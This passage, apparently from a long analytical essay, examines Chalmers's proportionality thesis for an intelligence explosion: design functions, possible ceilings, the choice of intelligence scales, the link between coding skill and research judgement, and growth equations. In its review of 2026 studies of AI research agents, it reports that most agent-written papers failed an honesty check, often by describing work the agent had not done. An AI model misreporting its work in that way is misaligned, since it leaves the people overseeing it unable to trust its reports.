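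The example with e at 0.98 meets this condition. A designer at the human level can build a machine 10% better than itself, and a designer at 100 times that level can still build one about 0.3% better. The ratio D(x)/x falls as x rises, contrary to the thesis, but it is still above 1 at 100 times the human level.

The proof fails without continuity. One counterexample again uses a scale on which humans score 100. Any designer below 120 can build a machine halfway between itself and 120, and any designer at 120 or above can build one 10 points better than itself. Every designer can therefore surpass itself, but a line of machines that starts from humans scores 110, 115, 117.5 and so on, and never reaches 120, where the 10-point gains would begin. This might happen if further progress depended on an insight that no system below 120 could have. Any guaranteed minimum gain would rule this case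 out, because the gains below 120 shrink towards zero.

Someone who expects a ceiling therefore has to show more than diminishing returns. For there to be a ceiling, D must either jump in this way or fall to x or below somewhere before T. Someone who expects superintelligence has to argue that D stays above x over the whole range, not only at the human level. Meeting this condition also doesn't guarantee fast progress. If the smallest gain in any generation were 0.01%, the condition would guarantee only that the line reaches 100 times the human level within about 46,000 generations.

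### What could set the ceiling

Ord distinguishes six kinds of ceiling that an AI's intelligence or efficiency might approach. The highest are limits of intelligence itself. Even a perfect reasoner would have to do experiments to learn about the world, and would lose some games because the rules favour the other side. It might also be unable to predict chaotic systems or systems that contain other agents. A ceiling of this kind could be very high. According to Chalmers, McDermott himself thought it would be surprising if the minimum intelligence needed for civilisation were also the maximum possible.

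Resources could impose a lower ceiling, even on a system with the best possible algorithms and hardware. Ord notes that the Sun is one of roughly 200 billion stars in the galaxy. If intelligence depends on the available energy and matter, a civilisation confined to one star may have to wait a long time before its intelligence can grow further, since expansion through space is slow.

Other ceilings apply only to a particular way of building machines. The best possible silicon chip may do far less computing with given resources than physics allows, and the best possible neural network may be much less intelligent than another program using the same amount of computing. A line of designers could level off near either limit and then improve again if one of them invented a new kind of chip or algorithm. If D(x) covers only neural networks, it may therefore meet the line D(x) = x at a level where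 a designer free to try other approaches could still design something more intelligent than itself. Similarly, in the version of the thesis that applies only to systems with some property φ, choosing "is a neural network" as φ would build the ceiling of neural networks into the argument.

Training data could be another limit. Ord suggests that the data people have, or could collect during an intelligence explosion, lack much of the information that some fields require, especially knowledge that is hard to put into words. A system might then become very intelligent in most respects but remain unable to learn certain skills. More intelligence would help with these skills only to the extent that it helped the system gather the missing information.

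Finally, the rise may stall before any of these limits because of shortcomings in the AI that started it. Ord mentions that a system's growing size or complexity might hinder it, so improvement could stop while much better designs were still possible. He criticises discussions that tacitly assume an intelligence explosion would end only at the limits of intelligence and then treat the final system as omniscient or perfectly rational. If explosions can stop earlier, those that start from different AIs may end at very different levels of intelligence.

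## Choosing a scale on which "proportionate" has a meaning

All the scores so far, such as the machine at 110 and the ceiling at 1.21, were on scales invented for the example. Applying the proportionality thesis to real machines requires a scale on which a statement like "10% more intelligent" is either true or false. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) lists the lack of a clear measure of intelligence first among Walsh's objections to the singularity.

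Researchers disagree about what intelligence is. The AI researcher François Chollet, for example, equates it with how efficiently a system learns new skills, not with the skills it already has. But even if everyone agreed on how to rank all AI systems from least to most intelligent, they would still have to decide what numbers to give those systems. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* points out that few people recognise this as a separate problem. The choice of numbers matters a great deal for the thesis, because a ranking alone can't show whether gains are proportionate.

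### What "10% more intelligent" requires

An *ordinal* scale only ranks things. Places in a race show who finished ahead of whom but not by how much, and any renumbering that keeps the order gives the same information.

On an *interval* scale, such as Celsius or Fahrenheit, differences have a meaning too. A rise from 10°C to 20°C is as large as a rise from 20°C to 30°C, and this is still true in Fahrenheit. But percentages are meaningless on such scales because the zero point is only a convention, as a standard text on the measurement wiki Open Measure explains. Going from 10°C to 20°C doubles the number of degrees, but the same change in Fahrenheit is from 50 to 68, a rise of 36%.

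A *ratio* scale has a true zero, as mass and length do. Only the unit is a convention, so a parcel that is 10% heavier in kilograms is also 10% heavier in pounds.

The difference form of the thesis compares one gap in intelligence with another, so an interval scale is enough for it. The ratio form needs a true zero. In the earlier example, designers at 100 and 110 could build machines at 110 and 121, so both gains were 10%. Now move the zero up by 50 points. The designers score 50 and 60, a gain of 20%, and their machines score 60 and 71, a gain of only 18%. The ratio form is now false, although nothing about the designers or their machines has changed. (It does survive one change besides a change of unit. Squaring every score turns 10% gains into 21% gains, but it does so for designers and designs alike.)

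### The rescaling objection

Chalmers conceded in 2010 that his argument depends on how intelligence is measured. If it succeeds on one measure, he wrote, it will almost certainly fail on some rescaled version of that measure, perhaps a logarithmic one. His formal definitions allow such rescaling because they require only that a measure rank systems correctly. He added in parentheses that one might also want degrees of the measure to match degrees of the capacity.

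Switching to a logarithmic scale can make the ratio form false without changing how machines rank. Suppose each machine in a line scores 10% more than its creator, starting from humans at 1. The ratio form holds on this scale. If we replace each score x with 1 + ln x, where ln is the natural logarithm, humans still score 1, but each machine now scores about 0.095 points more than its creator. These equal steps are ever-smaller percentages, so the ratio form is false on the new scale. If superintelligence begins at 100 times the human score, the line takes 49 generations to reach it on the old scale and 1,039 on the new one. The two thresholds correspond to different machines, since a machine that scores 100 on the old scale scores only 5.6 on the new one.

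Chess uses both kinds of scale. Elo ratings come from a model that gives each player or program a strength. The odds that one player beats another are the ratio of their strengths, and the Elo rating is the logarithm of strength, adjusted by arbitrary constants. With the usual constants, a lead of 400 points means odds of ten to one. A program that gains 100 points a year improves linearly in Elo, while its odds against a fixed opponent grow exponentially, by 78% a year. Ord notes that some papers contrast chess with other fields because chess programs improve "only linearly". Those papers could equally well have reported exponential progress. He thinks overall measures of AI progress have the same defect, and he leaves open whether there is any fact about which scale is more natural.

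### A line with a ceiling on which the thesis holds exactly

Chalmers worried about scales on which the argument fails. A scale can also make the argument succeed when nothing remarkable is happening.

Let D(x) = 1.1 · √x, with humans at 1. The first machine scores 1.1, and by the ceiling formula no machine in the line ever passes 1.21. Consider how far a designer is below the ceiling, measured in logarithms:

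ln 1.21 − ln x.

Taking logarithms of D(x) gives ln 1.1 + ½ ln x. Since ln 1.1 is half of ln 1.21, the gap for the best design is

ln 1.21 − ln D(x) = ½ (ln 1.21 − ln x).

Each generation therefore halves the gap. Now define a new score as the reciprocal of the gap:

u = 1 / (ln 1.21 − ln x).

A smaller gap means a higher u, so u ranks the machines in the same order as x. Because the gap halves in each generation, u doubles.

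| Generation | Original score x | New score u | u as a multiple of the human score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (humans) | 1 | 5.2 | 1 |
| 1 | 1.100 | 10.5 | 2 |
| 2 | 1.154 | 21.0 | 4 |
| 3 | 1.182 | 42.0 | 8 |
| 4 | 1.196 | 83.9 | 16 |
| 7 | 1.208 | 671 | 128 |
| 10 | 1.2098 | 5,372 | 1,024 |

Measured by u, every designer can build a machine with exactly twice its own score, so the design elasticity is 1 and both forms of the thesis are true at every level the line reaches. The seventh-generation machine has more than 100 times the human score. Measured by x, the same machine scores 21% above humans, and its successors will never score much higher.

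This example meets all of Chalmers's formal conditions for a self-amplifying capacity, and his conclusion that arbitrarily high values will follow, absent defeaters, is true of u. But his full argument also requires that a high enough value of the self-amplifying capacity guarantee any desired level of some capacity of interest. The example fails this requirement if x measures the capacity of interest, because no value of u guarantees a level of 1.3.

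For almost any design function D, we can construct a scale on which the thesis holds exactly. Suppose that D is continuous, that better designers always build better machines, and that every designer in the line can design a machine better than itself. We give humans a score of 1 and the first machine a score of 2, and let the scores in between rise in any continuous way. We then give each designer's best machine twice the designer's score. The second machine gets 4, and the levels between the first and second machines get scores between 2 and 4, because each is the best design of some designer between humans and the first machine. If we continue in this way, the thesis holds over the whole line. If we instead give each best machine its designer's score plus 1, the ratio form of the thesis is false over the whole line.

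If we can choose any scale for intelligence, the thesis means little more than that each designer can build a system more intelligent than itself. It has more content only if the scale is based on something other than the sequence of designs, such as which tasks systems can do or how long they take to do them.

The AI theorist Marcus Hutter had noticed a similar effect in *Can Intelligence Explode?* (2012). He imagined a world that consists only of chess, where perfect play has an intelligence I of 1 and the best program at time t has an intelligence of t. As t approaches 1, the programs approach perfection, and their intelligence goes to infinity if it is measured as 1/(1 − I) instead of I. Hutter doubted that a real intelligence explosion would accompany this mathematical one, since a program at t + 0.001 is only a tiny bit more intelligent than a program at t.

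But he also gave a reason not to dismiss stretched scales. Among near-perfect competitors, a tiny advantage might decide which of them survives or holds power, as split seconds decide a race. Engineers use a stretched scale for a similar reason when they report the mean time between failures. A machine that improves from 99% to 99.9% reliability has gained less than one percentage point, but it now does 1,000 tasks per failure instead of 100. Which of these figures better measures the improvement depends on what the machine is for.

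### What stays the same on every scale

Rescaling intelligence in a way that preserves order does not change which of two systems is more intelligent, or whether a designer can build something better than itself. It also does not change whether a line of machines ever reaches a particular system's level, or how many generations that takes. If the 49th machine in a line is the first to surpass a given rival, it is the first on every such scale.

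The earlier condition for ruling out a ceiling below a level T also depends only on order and continuity, so a continuous rescaling cannot change it. T must be specified as the level of a particular system or ability, not as a number such as 100.

Whether the proportionality thesis is true depends on the scale used to measure intelligence. The design elasticity also depends on the scale, as do whether returns diminish, whether growth is exponential or linear, and whether a machine is 100 times as intelligent as a human.

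This suggests checking any claimed explosion by naming a system that the line is supposed to surpass. Suppose that a machine from outside the line scores 1.5 on the original scale in the example above. The formula for u gives it about −4.7, which is lower than the human score, so u no longer ranks systems correctly. The ceiling was hidden on u only because u left out every system above it. Any scale that ranks this machine correctly has to give it a finite score higher than that of every machine in the line.

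Ord proves a related result about finite-time singularities. He calls two measures *similar* if, whenever either grows without bound, the other does too. Intelligence x and its logarithm are similar, because when x grows without bound, so does log x. If one of two similar measures passes every finite level before some date, the other does too, so a forecaster can use either to look for a singularity. Ord notes that the result does not extend to growth that is merely faster than exponential, because a quantity can grow faster than any exponential while its logarithm does not.

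The measures x and u are not similar, since u can rise forever while x stays below 1.21. The mean time between failures and the percentage of tasks a machine gets right are not similar either. When the percentage reaches 100, the time between failures becomes infinite, although nothing impossible has happened. Ord compares this to a *coordinate singularity* in physics. Karl Schwarzschild's 1916 description of a black hole contained an infinity at the event horizon, and physicists took decades to establish that it came from his choice of coordinates. But no change of coordinates removes the infinity at the centre of the black hole.

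### Human judgement as the standard

Chalmers answered the rescaling objection by restricting the argument to certain measures. They must agree with intuitive measures of intelligence well enough for the conclusion to capture the intuitive claim that there will be AI far more intelligent than humans. This excludes u, unless a machine counts as far more intelligent than humans when it is 21% ahead of them on an already accepted scale.

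Intuition is a weak standard for anything finer than a ranking. Most people would agree that the mathematician Alan Turing was more intelligent than the average person, but few have an opinion on whether he was 10% or 100% more intelligent, and the ratio form of the thesis needs such figures. People have also formed their intuitions by comparing humans and animals, so those intuitions provide little evidence about the size of a step between two machines that are both well beyond any human.

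The philosopher Daniel Dennett objected that any measure of intelligence humans devise will be so anthropocentric that it distorts what it is supposed to measure. Chalmers replied that such a measure will at least capture something humans care about, so the conclusion would be enormously significant if the argument is sound. He also said that the argument might work on a less anthropocentric measure, and that Dennett had given no reason to reject any of its premises.

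The reply is a good defence of the conclusion's importance, but it gives less support to the proportionality thesis, which has to be true on the same measure that makes the conclusion important. A measure built around human concerns might give weight to conversation, tact and general knowledge, which may have little to do with designing machines. A large gain on that measure could then bring hardly any gain in the ability to design them.

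### Measures of intelligence in general

The most familiar measure of intelligence is IQ. Test designers set the average score of a reference population at 100 and usually set one standard deviation, a measure of how widely scores spread, at 15 points. A person with an IQ of 130 is therefore two standard deviations above average. This does not make them 30% more intelligent than average, because an IQ of 0 does not mean no intelligence. IQ is at best an interval scale, on which differences between scores are meaningful but ratios are not, and even those differences are based on how people rank against each other. If scores follow the usual bell curve, about one person in a billion has an IQ of 190 or more, so test designers could not find enough people to check what a higher score should mean.

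Chalmers nevertheless used IQ points in answering the economist Robin Hanson, who had argued that intelligence is already rising without AI. IQ scores have risen by about three points per decade, a trend called the Flynn effect. Chalmers calculated that this would add 90 points in 300 years, which he judged would be greater-than-human intelligence by present standards but not superintelligence. The calculation is reasonable as a rough answer to Hanson, but it extends the IQ scale far beyond the range of human scores that define it.

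Shane Legg and Hutter proposed a measure that applies to machines as well as people. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, began from the idea that intelligence is an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. An environment here is anything that responds to the agent's actions with observations and rewards, such as a game, and the total reward it can give is at most 1. The universal intelligence of an agent π is

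Υ(π) = the sum, over all computable environments μ, of 2^(−K(μ)) × V(μ, π).

V(μ, π) is the agent's expected total reward in environment μ. K(μ), the environment's complexity, is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. Simpler environments get more weight, about a thousandth for one that takes 10 bits to describe and about a millionth for one that takes 20. IBM's chess computer Deep Blue gets a very low score because it can only play chess. A crude program that just remembers which actions brought rewards would score higher.

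This scale has a true zero, meaning no reward anywhere, and a maximum, reached by AIXI, a theoretical agent that always chooses the action with the highest expected reward. Because all scores lie between 0 and 1, the ratio form cannot hold without limit. If humans scored 0.2, no system could score more than five times as much, and a line of machines starting at the human score could make at most 16 successive gains of 10%. A machine could score 100 times as much as humans only if humans score 0.01 or less. Hutter called the position of humans on this scale an open question. He doubted that they are close to the top, but could not rule it out.

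The percentages also depend on the choice of programming language, or more exactly the "reference machine" that runs the programs. Switching machines changes the complexity of each environment by at most a fixed number of bits, which Legg and Hutter expect to be small for reasonable machines. But complexity is in the exponent, so a change of ten bits alters an environment's weight by a factor of about a thousand. *Distribution of Environments in Formal Measures of Intelligence* (Hibbard, 2008) showed that the measure is unbiased only if the choice of machine is restricted. The measure is also hard to apply in practice, because no program can compute the complexity K of every environment. *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011) calls it a theoretical definition that is unsuitable for evaluating real agents directly.

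The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky instead measures *optimisation power*, the ability to bring about outcomes that would be very unlikely by chance. In *Optimization*, Yudkowsky (2008) ranks all possible outcomes by the system's preferences and finds the fraction that are at least as good as the one it achieved. The score in bits is the base-2 logarithm of one divided by that fraction. A system that achieves the second-best of eight outcomes has a fraction of two in eight, or one in four, and scores 2 bits. A fraction of one in a million gives a score of about 20 bits.

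Bits have a true zero, because a system that ends up with the worst possible outcome scores 0. But the choice between bits and the odds behind them is the same as the choice between Elo ratings and strengths. Ten per cent more than 20 bits is 22 bits, a target four times as small, while ten per cent more than 200 bits is 220 bits, a target about a million times as small. Suppose every designer could build a machine that hits a target half the size of the smallest the designer can hit. The ratio form would then be true of the odds, which would double each generation, but not of the bits, which would rise by only one. In *Measuring Optimization Power*, Yudkowsky uses the logarithm because the odds are usually immense. One would have to shuffle the letters of a book far more than a trillion times to get a play as good as Shakespeare's. This makes the logarithm convenient, but does not show that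 each extra bit is an equal step in intelligence.

The score also depends on how one counts outcomes. *How to measure optimisation power* raises the question of what a million random tries would be. A good play is far less improbable as a random sequence of English words than as a random sequence of letters, so its author would score fewer bits if the tries were sequences of words. The definition also ignores the resources used, so a blind search through every possibility would score as high as any mind. Yudkowsky suggested dividing optimisation power by the resources used, because he thinks of intelligence as efficient optimisation. Muehlhauser (2013), in *What is Intelligence?*, adopted much the same formula, though he used "optimization power" for Legg and Hutter's broader idea of achieving goals across many environments. The result depends on which resource one divides by, since a system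 may be twice as efficient in time but no more efficient in energy. Yudkowsky also accepted that nobody can measure optimisation exactly outside small, formal domains.

### Measures that researchers apply to real AI systems

Effective compute is the amount of computing that goes into an AI system, adjusted for the efficiency of its algorithms. If new algorithms achieve the same results with half the computing, effective compute doubles on the same hardware. This is a ratio scale, so "10% more" has an exact meaning, but it measures resources rather than intelligence. Ord calls a runaway rise in efficiency an "efficiency explosion" or a "labour explosion" to distinguish it from an intelligence explosion. He doubts that even unlimited effective compute would make today's kinds of system good at everything. Much of their recent progress comes from training on problems whose answers a computer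 can check, and they may level off at tasks without such a check.

The time horizon published by METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, is closer to what people mean by ability. It is the length of task at which a system succeeds in half of its attempts, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. A two-hour horizon is twice a one-hour horizon, so the ratio form of the thesis can be stated on this scale without first choosing a zero point.

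The horizon covers a narrower range of tasks, mostly routine professional work on a computer. The longest take people about 16 hours, so METR does not use the current set to estimate horizons beyond that. Ord compares the horizon to a mean time between failures. If the horizon became infinite, the system would be perfectly reliable at tasks of this kind, but it might still lack creativity or the ability to learn from few examples. Other systems might also solve much harder problems with much less computation. An infinite horizon could therefore be another coordinate singularity.

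The Epoch Capabilities Index, a broader measure from the research organisation Epoch AI, combines results from 41 benchmarks, which are standard sets of test problems. Few models have taken every benchmark, so Epoch AI works out the benchmarks' relative difficulty from the models that have taken several. A model scores higher if it does better on harder benchmarks.

Epoch AI's index is an interval scale. Epoch says that a single score is meaningless in isolation, but that a rise from 100 to 110 should in theory be as impressive as one from 140 to 150. It also warns that other quantities need not rise linearly with the index. When the index launched, for example, a gain of 5 points roughly corresponded to a doubling of METR's time horizon, so steady growth in the index would mean exponential growth in the horizon.

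Two of OpenAI's models from August 2025 show how much the percentages can differ between scales. In a table from Epoch AI, GPT-5 nano has an index score of 138.8 and GPT-5 mini, at a lower reasoning setting, has 142.0. The second score is 2.3% higher, but that percentage is meaningless because the index's zero is arbitrary. By the rule of 5 points per doubling, the 3.2-point difference would correspond to a time horizon about 55% longer. On FrontierMath, a benchmark of very difficult mathematics problems, GPT-5 nano scores 8% and GPT-5 mini scores 19%, so GPT-5 mini solved more than twice as many problems.

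The order of the models is much more stable across benchmarks than the distances between them. Epoch AI compared 15 benchmarks and found that their scores were related non-linearly, yet the average rank correlation between them was 0.73. (A rank correlation is 1 if two tests put the models in the same order and 0 if the two orders are unrelated.) Benchmarks in the same field, such as mathematics or coding, did not agree more closely than benchmarks in different fields, with a median correlation of 0.68 within fields and 0.79 across them. This is some evidence that today's models have a general order of ability, and evidence of this kind best supports claims about order.

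On the index, the thesis can take only its difference form. Where 5 points correspond to a doubling of the time horizon, this is the same as the ratio form stated in horizons. The thesis then requires that a designer with four times another's horizon be able to build a system with at least four times the horizon of the best system the other can build. Specifying the scale makes the thesis a claim that measurements could show to be false.

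## Whether intelligence and design ability rise together

Even with a sound scale of intelligence, the proportionality thesis fails if more intelligent machines are not better at designing intelligence. A new model might outperform its predecessor on questions of law, medicine and physics but be no better at AI research.

One way to avoid the problem is to make the claim about design ability itself, as Chalmers allowed when he replaced intelligence with a capacity G. The argument then needs the extra premise that other abilities rise with design ability, because a rise in design ability alone would not matter to most people.

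### An explosion without intelligence

Suppose that programming ability, G, is self-amplifying and so passes every finite level, absent defeaters. The extra premise links G to a second capacity, H, that people care about, such as some kind of reasoning.

The link is *loose tracking*. Within a class of systems, G loosely tracks H if enough G guarantees any given level of H, however much G that takes. More precisely, for every level y of H there is a level x of G such that any system in the class with G above x has H above y. The thesis requires strict tracking, in which each gain in G brings an equal percentage gain in H.

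Two invented formulas show the difference this makes. Suppose humans score 1 on both capacities and G rises by 10% per generation. If H = 1 + log₁₀ G, H reaches 2 after 25 generations and 10 after 218, by which time G has passed a billion. Returns diminish severely, but G still loosely tracks H. If instead H = 2 − 1/G, H always rises with G but never reaches 2. Two abilities can therefore rank every system in the same order, and in that sense correlate perfectly, while one explodes and the other levels off.

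Chalmers's examples of capacities that people care about include doing science, making weapons, bringing about world peace and being happy. He thought that most such capacities do not amplify themselves, so they will grow explosively only if they rise with one that does. It is easier to believe that science would do so than happiness, because programming and science both involve forming hypotheses and finding errors, while there is no obvious reason why a better programmer should be happier.

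But H can also rise indirectly. Chalmers pointed out that G need not track H if it tracks H′, the ability to *create* systems with H. An excellent designer might be miserable and still know how to build happy systems. Those systems could be the next designers in the main line, or offshoots that design nothing. The designers would have to choose to build them, so an explosion in happiness would depend on what the designers want as well as what they can do.

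They would also have to recognise success. The designer of a chess program can test it by playing it against the previous version, but there is no comparable test for whether a system has become happier or wiser. The indirect route would therefore probably work best for capacities that are easy to measure.

### Narrow and broad capacities

The choice of G involves a trade-off between how plausible it is that G amplifies itself and how much G implies about other abilities. If G is skill at improving code to meet a measurable target, such as running faster, a system can apply it to the code that trains its successor and check the result. It is fairly plausible that such a skill amplifies itself, at least for a while, but it implies very little about ability in science or politics. If G is general intelligence, high G brings scientific ability almost by definition, but the claim that G amplifies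 itself is then the original thesis and faces the same objection. Programming ability lies somewhere between the two.

Evidence from people does not settle how closely mental skills go together in machines. People who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others, and psychologists call the common factor *g*, for general intelligence. Chalmers warned that correlations found in humans may not hold in artificial systems. Humans share a brain architecture and acquire many skills together, while engineers can build a machine like Deep Blue that only plays chess. Epoch AI found that today's models rank similarly on different benchmarks, but the next generation of models might come from quite different methods.

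Chalmers called a failure of this kind a "correlation obstacle". Programming ability might explode while the ability to solve scientific or social problems, wage war or make peace barely changed. He considered the extent of the correlations an open question, but suspected that enough capacities would rise, directly or indirectly, to make any explosion interesting.

### When only some parts of design improve

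The same objection applies to the skills that make up design ability. Designing an AI system involves choosing research questions, writing code, running experiments, interpreting the results, and deciding what to do next. A better programmer is not automatically better at the other tasks.

To see what happens when one part stalls, suppose that design depends equally on coding skill s and research judgement j, with humans at 1 on both. The best successor a designer can build has a coding skill of

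1.1 × √(s × j).

If judgement always keeps pace with coding, each generation is 10% better than the last and there is no ceiling. If judgement stays at 1, the formula becomes 1.1 × √s, which has a ceiling of 1.21. If judgement stays at 1 and coding skill cannot make up for it at all, the successor's skill is 1.1 times the lower of s and j, so the first machine and every later one score only 1.1.

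Any part of the work that doesn't get faster also limits the speed of the whole. If coding and running experiments take 70% of the time on a project, a machine that does both instantly will finish the project at most 3.3 times as fast, because the remaining 30% is no faster.

In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) list hard-to-automate tasks among four frictions that could prevent such an explosion. They cite a model in which sufficiently fast automation of both software and hardware research overcomes this friction, but add that nobody has data on which tasks will stay hard or how much they will hold back the rest. The formulas above assume that judgement does not improve. It would improve if better coders could build systems with better judgement, which is Chalmers's indirect route, but again they would need some way to measure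 judgement.

### Engineering without research judgement

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, tested several of these parts together. They chose two papers that had been submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, but were not yet public. They gave each paper's central question to an AI agent, a model that can use software tools and work through a long task on its own. The agent had to write a paper answering the question, and it could not look up the original findings because they were not online. The original authors then reviewed the agent's paper as they would a conference submission.

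One question was about the personas that language models adopt and how far people can control them. The other was how to detect when tables of data have changed too much for a model's predictions to be reliable. The agents ran on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 to spend on the model, and further credit for experiments.

The agents did all the engineering. They reviewed the literature, repaired failing machines and ran hundreds of experiments. People intervened only to fix a bug in the software around the model, extend the deadline by a day and ask for a more readable draft. Nine of the eleven project collaborators who had answered a question about this beforehand had expected the agents to get stuck on errors they could not resolve.

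The original authors nevertheless rejected both papers, giving one 2 out of 6 and the other 1. They thought the agents' first hypotheses were reasonable and much like their own early ideas, but the agents tested them on small sets of artificial or hand-picked data and quickly abandoned them. The agent working on personas had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. The other ruled out six approaches within 14 hours, then argued that no such detector could exist. Viet Nguyen, who reviewed that paper, called the inference "a huge leap".

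AI reviewers had raised many of the same objections during the work. The agents mostly responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims, and neither started again. Current models may be better at criticising research than at acting on criticism. But as Kirgis and colleagues note, both papers were bad, so a reviewer that rejected everything would have looked equally perceptive.

A second run on the detection question, with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and different software, had most of the same faults. It used real data that had changed over time, a clear improvement. But nearly all its money went to small trials of different ideas, which left little to test the best one properly.

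Two questions are a small sample, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers and had already answered the questions themselves. The core team also disclosed that some of its members are known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is near. These biases might have lowered the agents' scores by a point or so, but they probably do not explain scores this low. A bigger uncertainty is whether progress in AI depends on open-ended questions like these. Much of it might come from raising well-defined scores, and agents do better at that. Chen, Wen and Kirchner report in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* that agents found training methods that significantly reduced ten kinds of misbehaviour, as measured by public benchmarks.

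### Later tests of judgement

Researchers have since tested the parts of judgement separately. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) tested how well models choose what to work on. Experienced researchers rated proposals for AI safety research, and models then picked the better proposal in each of 92 pairs. The best model, Anthropic's Fable 5, scored 60%, compared with 50% for guessing and about 77% for human researchers by the team's estimate. Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored close to chance, though they were among the leaders on general tests of agents.

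With so few pairs, each model's score is uncertain by about ten percentage points either way. Nobody carried out the proposals, so the test also measures agreement with researchers rather than whether the proposals work. A model with better judgment than the researchers would lose marks for disagreeing with them. Chan and colleagues mention that AI systems have sometimes beaten experts at predicting which research ideas will work.

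In *rTaste* (Kanke, 2026), six models, including the more recent GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, read new papers on language processing, proposed five small experiments at a time and ranked them. A separate agent then attempted every experiment. AI auditors judged 194 of the 415 proposals sound, valuable and new, but only 5% of the completed experiments opened a new direction. The experiment a model ranked first was the auditors' favourite 38% of the time, compared with 20% for a random pick, but the experiment it had written down first did about as well. The study had no human comparison, and two of the three auditors were among the models tested.

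Designing experiments for a problem that someone else has chosen is a different skill, and models seem to be improving at it quickly. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measures this skill by how much computing a model's experiments use. A model that matches an expert's score with half the expert's experimental computing has twice the expert's "experimental taste". This is a ratio scale, so it suits the ratio form of the thesis. On eight research tasks, the experimental taste of the leading models has doubled about every three months since December 2025, compared with every fourteen months before that. The uncertainty range for the recent doubling time is 1.7 to 5.0 months, but even 5.0 months is much faster than the earlier trend.

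Whole research projects remain harder. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Into the Unknown*, asked nine agents to pursue 15 unpublished research directions in fields such as quantum computing and plasma physics. The scientists who proposed the directions also set the conditions for success. None of the 135 resulting papers met all the conditions for its direction, and 114 failed an honesty check, often because they described work that the agent had not done.

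An all-or-nothing standard hides differences between models, and 128 of the papers failed it partly because of missing files or records. Claude Opus 4.8 met 60% of the individual requirements for the research itself and 65% of those for honesty, while Opus 5.5 met 80% and 90%. GPT-6 Astra did best on both, but it also graded the papers.

### A lasting gap or a lag

These results could reflect a lasting gap between engineering and judgement. Code either runs or fails, so developers can train a model on millions of attempts with quick, reliable feedback. It may take years to find out whether a research question was worth asking, and experts disagree in the meantime. Before Baig and colleagues had their researchers discuss the proposals, the estimated agreement between them was only 53%. If good feedback on judgement stays this scarce, later models may excel at engineering but have mediocre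 judgement, and further improvement will depend on human judgement. People do seem to provide that judgement at present. Kanke cites a METR assessment that found no evidence of agents setting research agendas or making budget decisions at any of four leading AI companies.

On the other reading, judgement is improving too but started improving later. The rapid gains in experimental taste support this, as does the difference between Opus 4.8 and Opus 5.5 on scientific projects. Baig and colleagues think future models could close the gap they found. There is also a commercial reason to expect progress. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) argue in *From AGI to ASI* that tasks that still need humans would become economic bottlenecks, which would increase the pressure to automate them.

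The evidence for a lag is good when someone else has set the problem, but much weaker when the model has to choose one. Kirgis and colleagues plan to repeat their test with newer models on more papers. If the agents' engineering improves further but authors keep rejecting the papers for the same reasons, a lasting gap will become more likely.

Even if later models close the gap, it will matter who closed it, because the thesis is about what a better designer can build. If human researchers find out how to train good judgement, this will show that judgement and coding can rise together in machines, but not that a machine with better coding skills could itself have produced the better judgement.

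## Growth equations: explosion, steady growth or slowdown

The design function counts progress in generations, so it can predict how far a line of machines will get but not when. Researchers who want to predict dates usually ignore the separate generations and write an equation for how fast AI is improving at each moment, given how good it already is.

In most of these equations the improving quantity is software quality, A, which is how much research labour a fixed stock of computing hardware can supply. If A doubles, the same chips do the work of twice as many researchers. The simplest equation is

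dA/dt = k · A^p.

The left side is the rate at which A rises. The constant k scales this rate, and the growth exponent p determines how the rate depends on A. Doubling A multiplies the rate by 2^p.

### Three values of the exponent

Suppose A starts at 1 and grows at first by 50% a year, so k is 0.5. (This is the rate at the first instant; if it stayed constant and compounded continuously, A would grow by 65% in the first year.) After t years, A is (1 + t/4)² when p is 0.5, exp(t/2) when p is 1, and 1/(1 − t/4)² when p is 1.5.

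| Year | p = 0.5 | p = 1 | p = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1.6 | 1.6 | 1.8 |
| 2 | 2.3 | 2.7 | 4 |
| 3 | 3.1 | 4.5 | 16 |
| 3.9 | 3.9 | 7.0 | 1,600 |
| 4 | 4 | 7.4 | infinite |
| 10 | 12 | 148 | no value |

The doubling times explain the differences. With p at 1, A doubles every 1.39 years. With p at 0.5, the first doubling takes 1.66 years, the second 2.34 and the third 3.31, each 41% longer than the last. With p at 1.5, the doublings take 1.17, 0.83 and 0.59 years, each 29% shorter than the last. These times add up to exactly four years, so A doubles infinitely many times before year four, which is called a finite-time singularity. For any p above 1, the singularity comes after 1/(k(p − 1)) years, which is 20 years if p is 1.1 and 200 years if p is 1.01.

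When p is below 1, A's percentage growth rate falls over time, but its yearly gains can still rise. With p at 0.5, for example, A gains more each year than the year before. Growth is a straight line when p is 0, and the yearly gains shrink only when p is negative.

Whether p is above or below 1 determines the long-run course of growth, but it matters less for how soon A reaches a particular level. With the same initial growth rate of 50% a year, A reaches 100 after 11.7 years if p is 0.9, 9.2 years if p is 1, and 7.4 years if p is 1.1. It takes 36 years if p is 0.5 and 3.6 years if p is 1.5.

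### Where the exponent comes from

The usual derivation starts from a model of innovation that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995. Research output in the model depends on the number of researchers, L, and on the technology they already have:

dA/dt = q · L^λ · A^(1−β).

Here q is a constant for research productivity. The exponent λ accounts for researchers duplicating one another's work. If λ is 0.6, twice as many researchers produce only 1.52 times as much. The exponent β accounts for improvements becoming harder to find. If β is 0.4, each time A doubles, a further 1% improvement takes 1.32 times as much research output.

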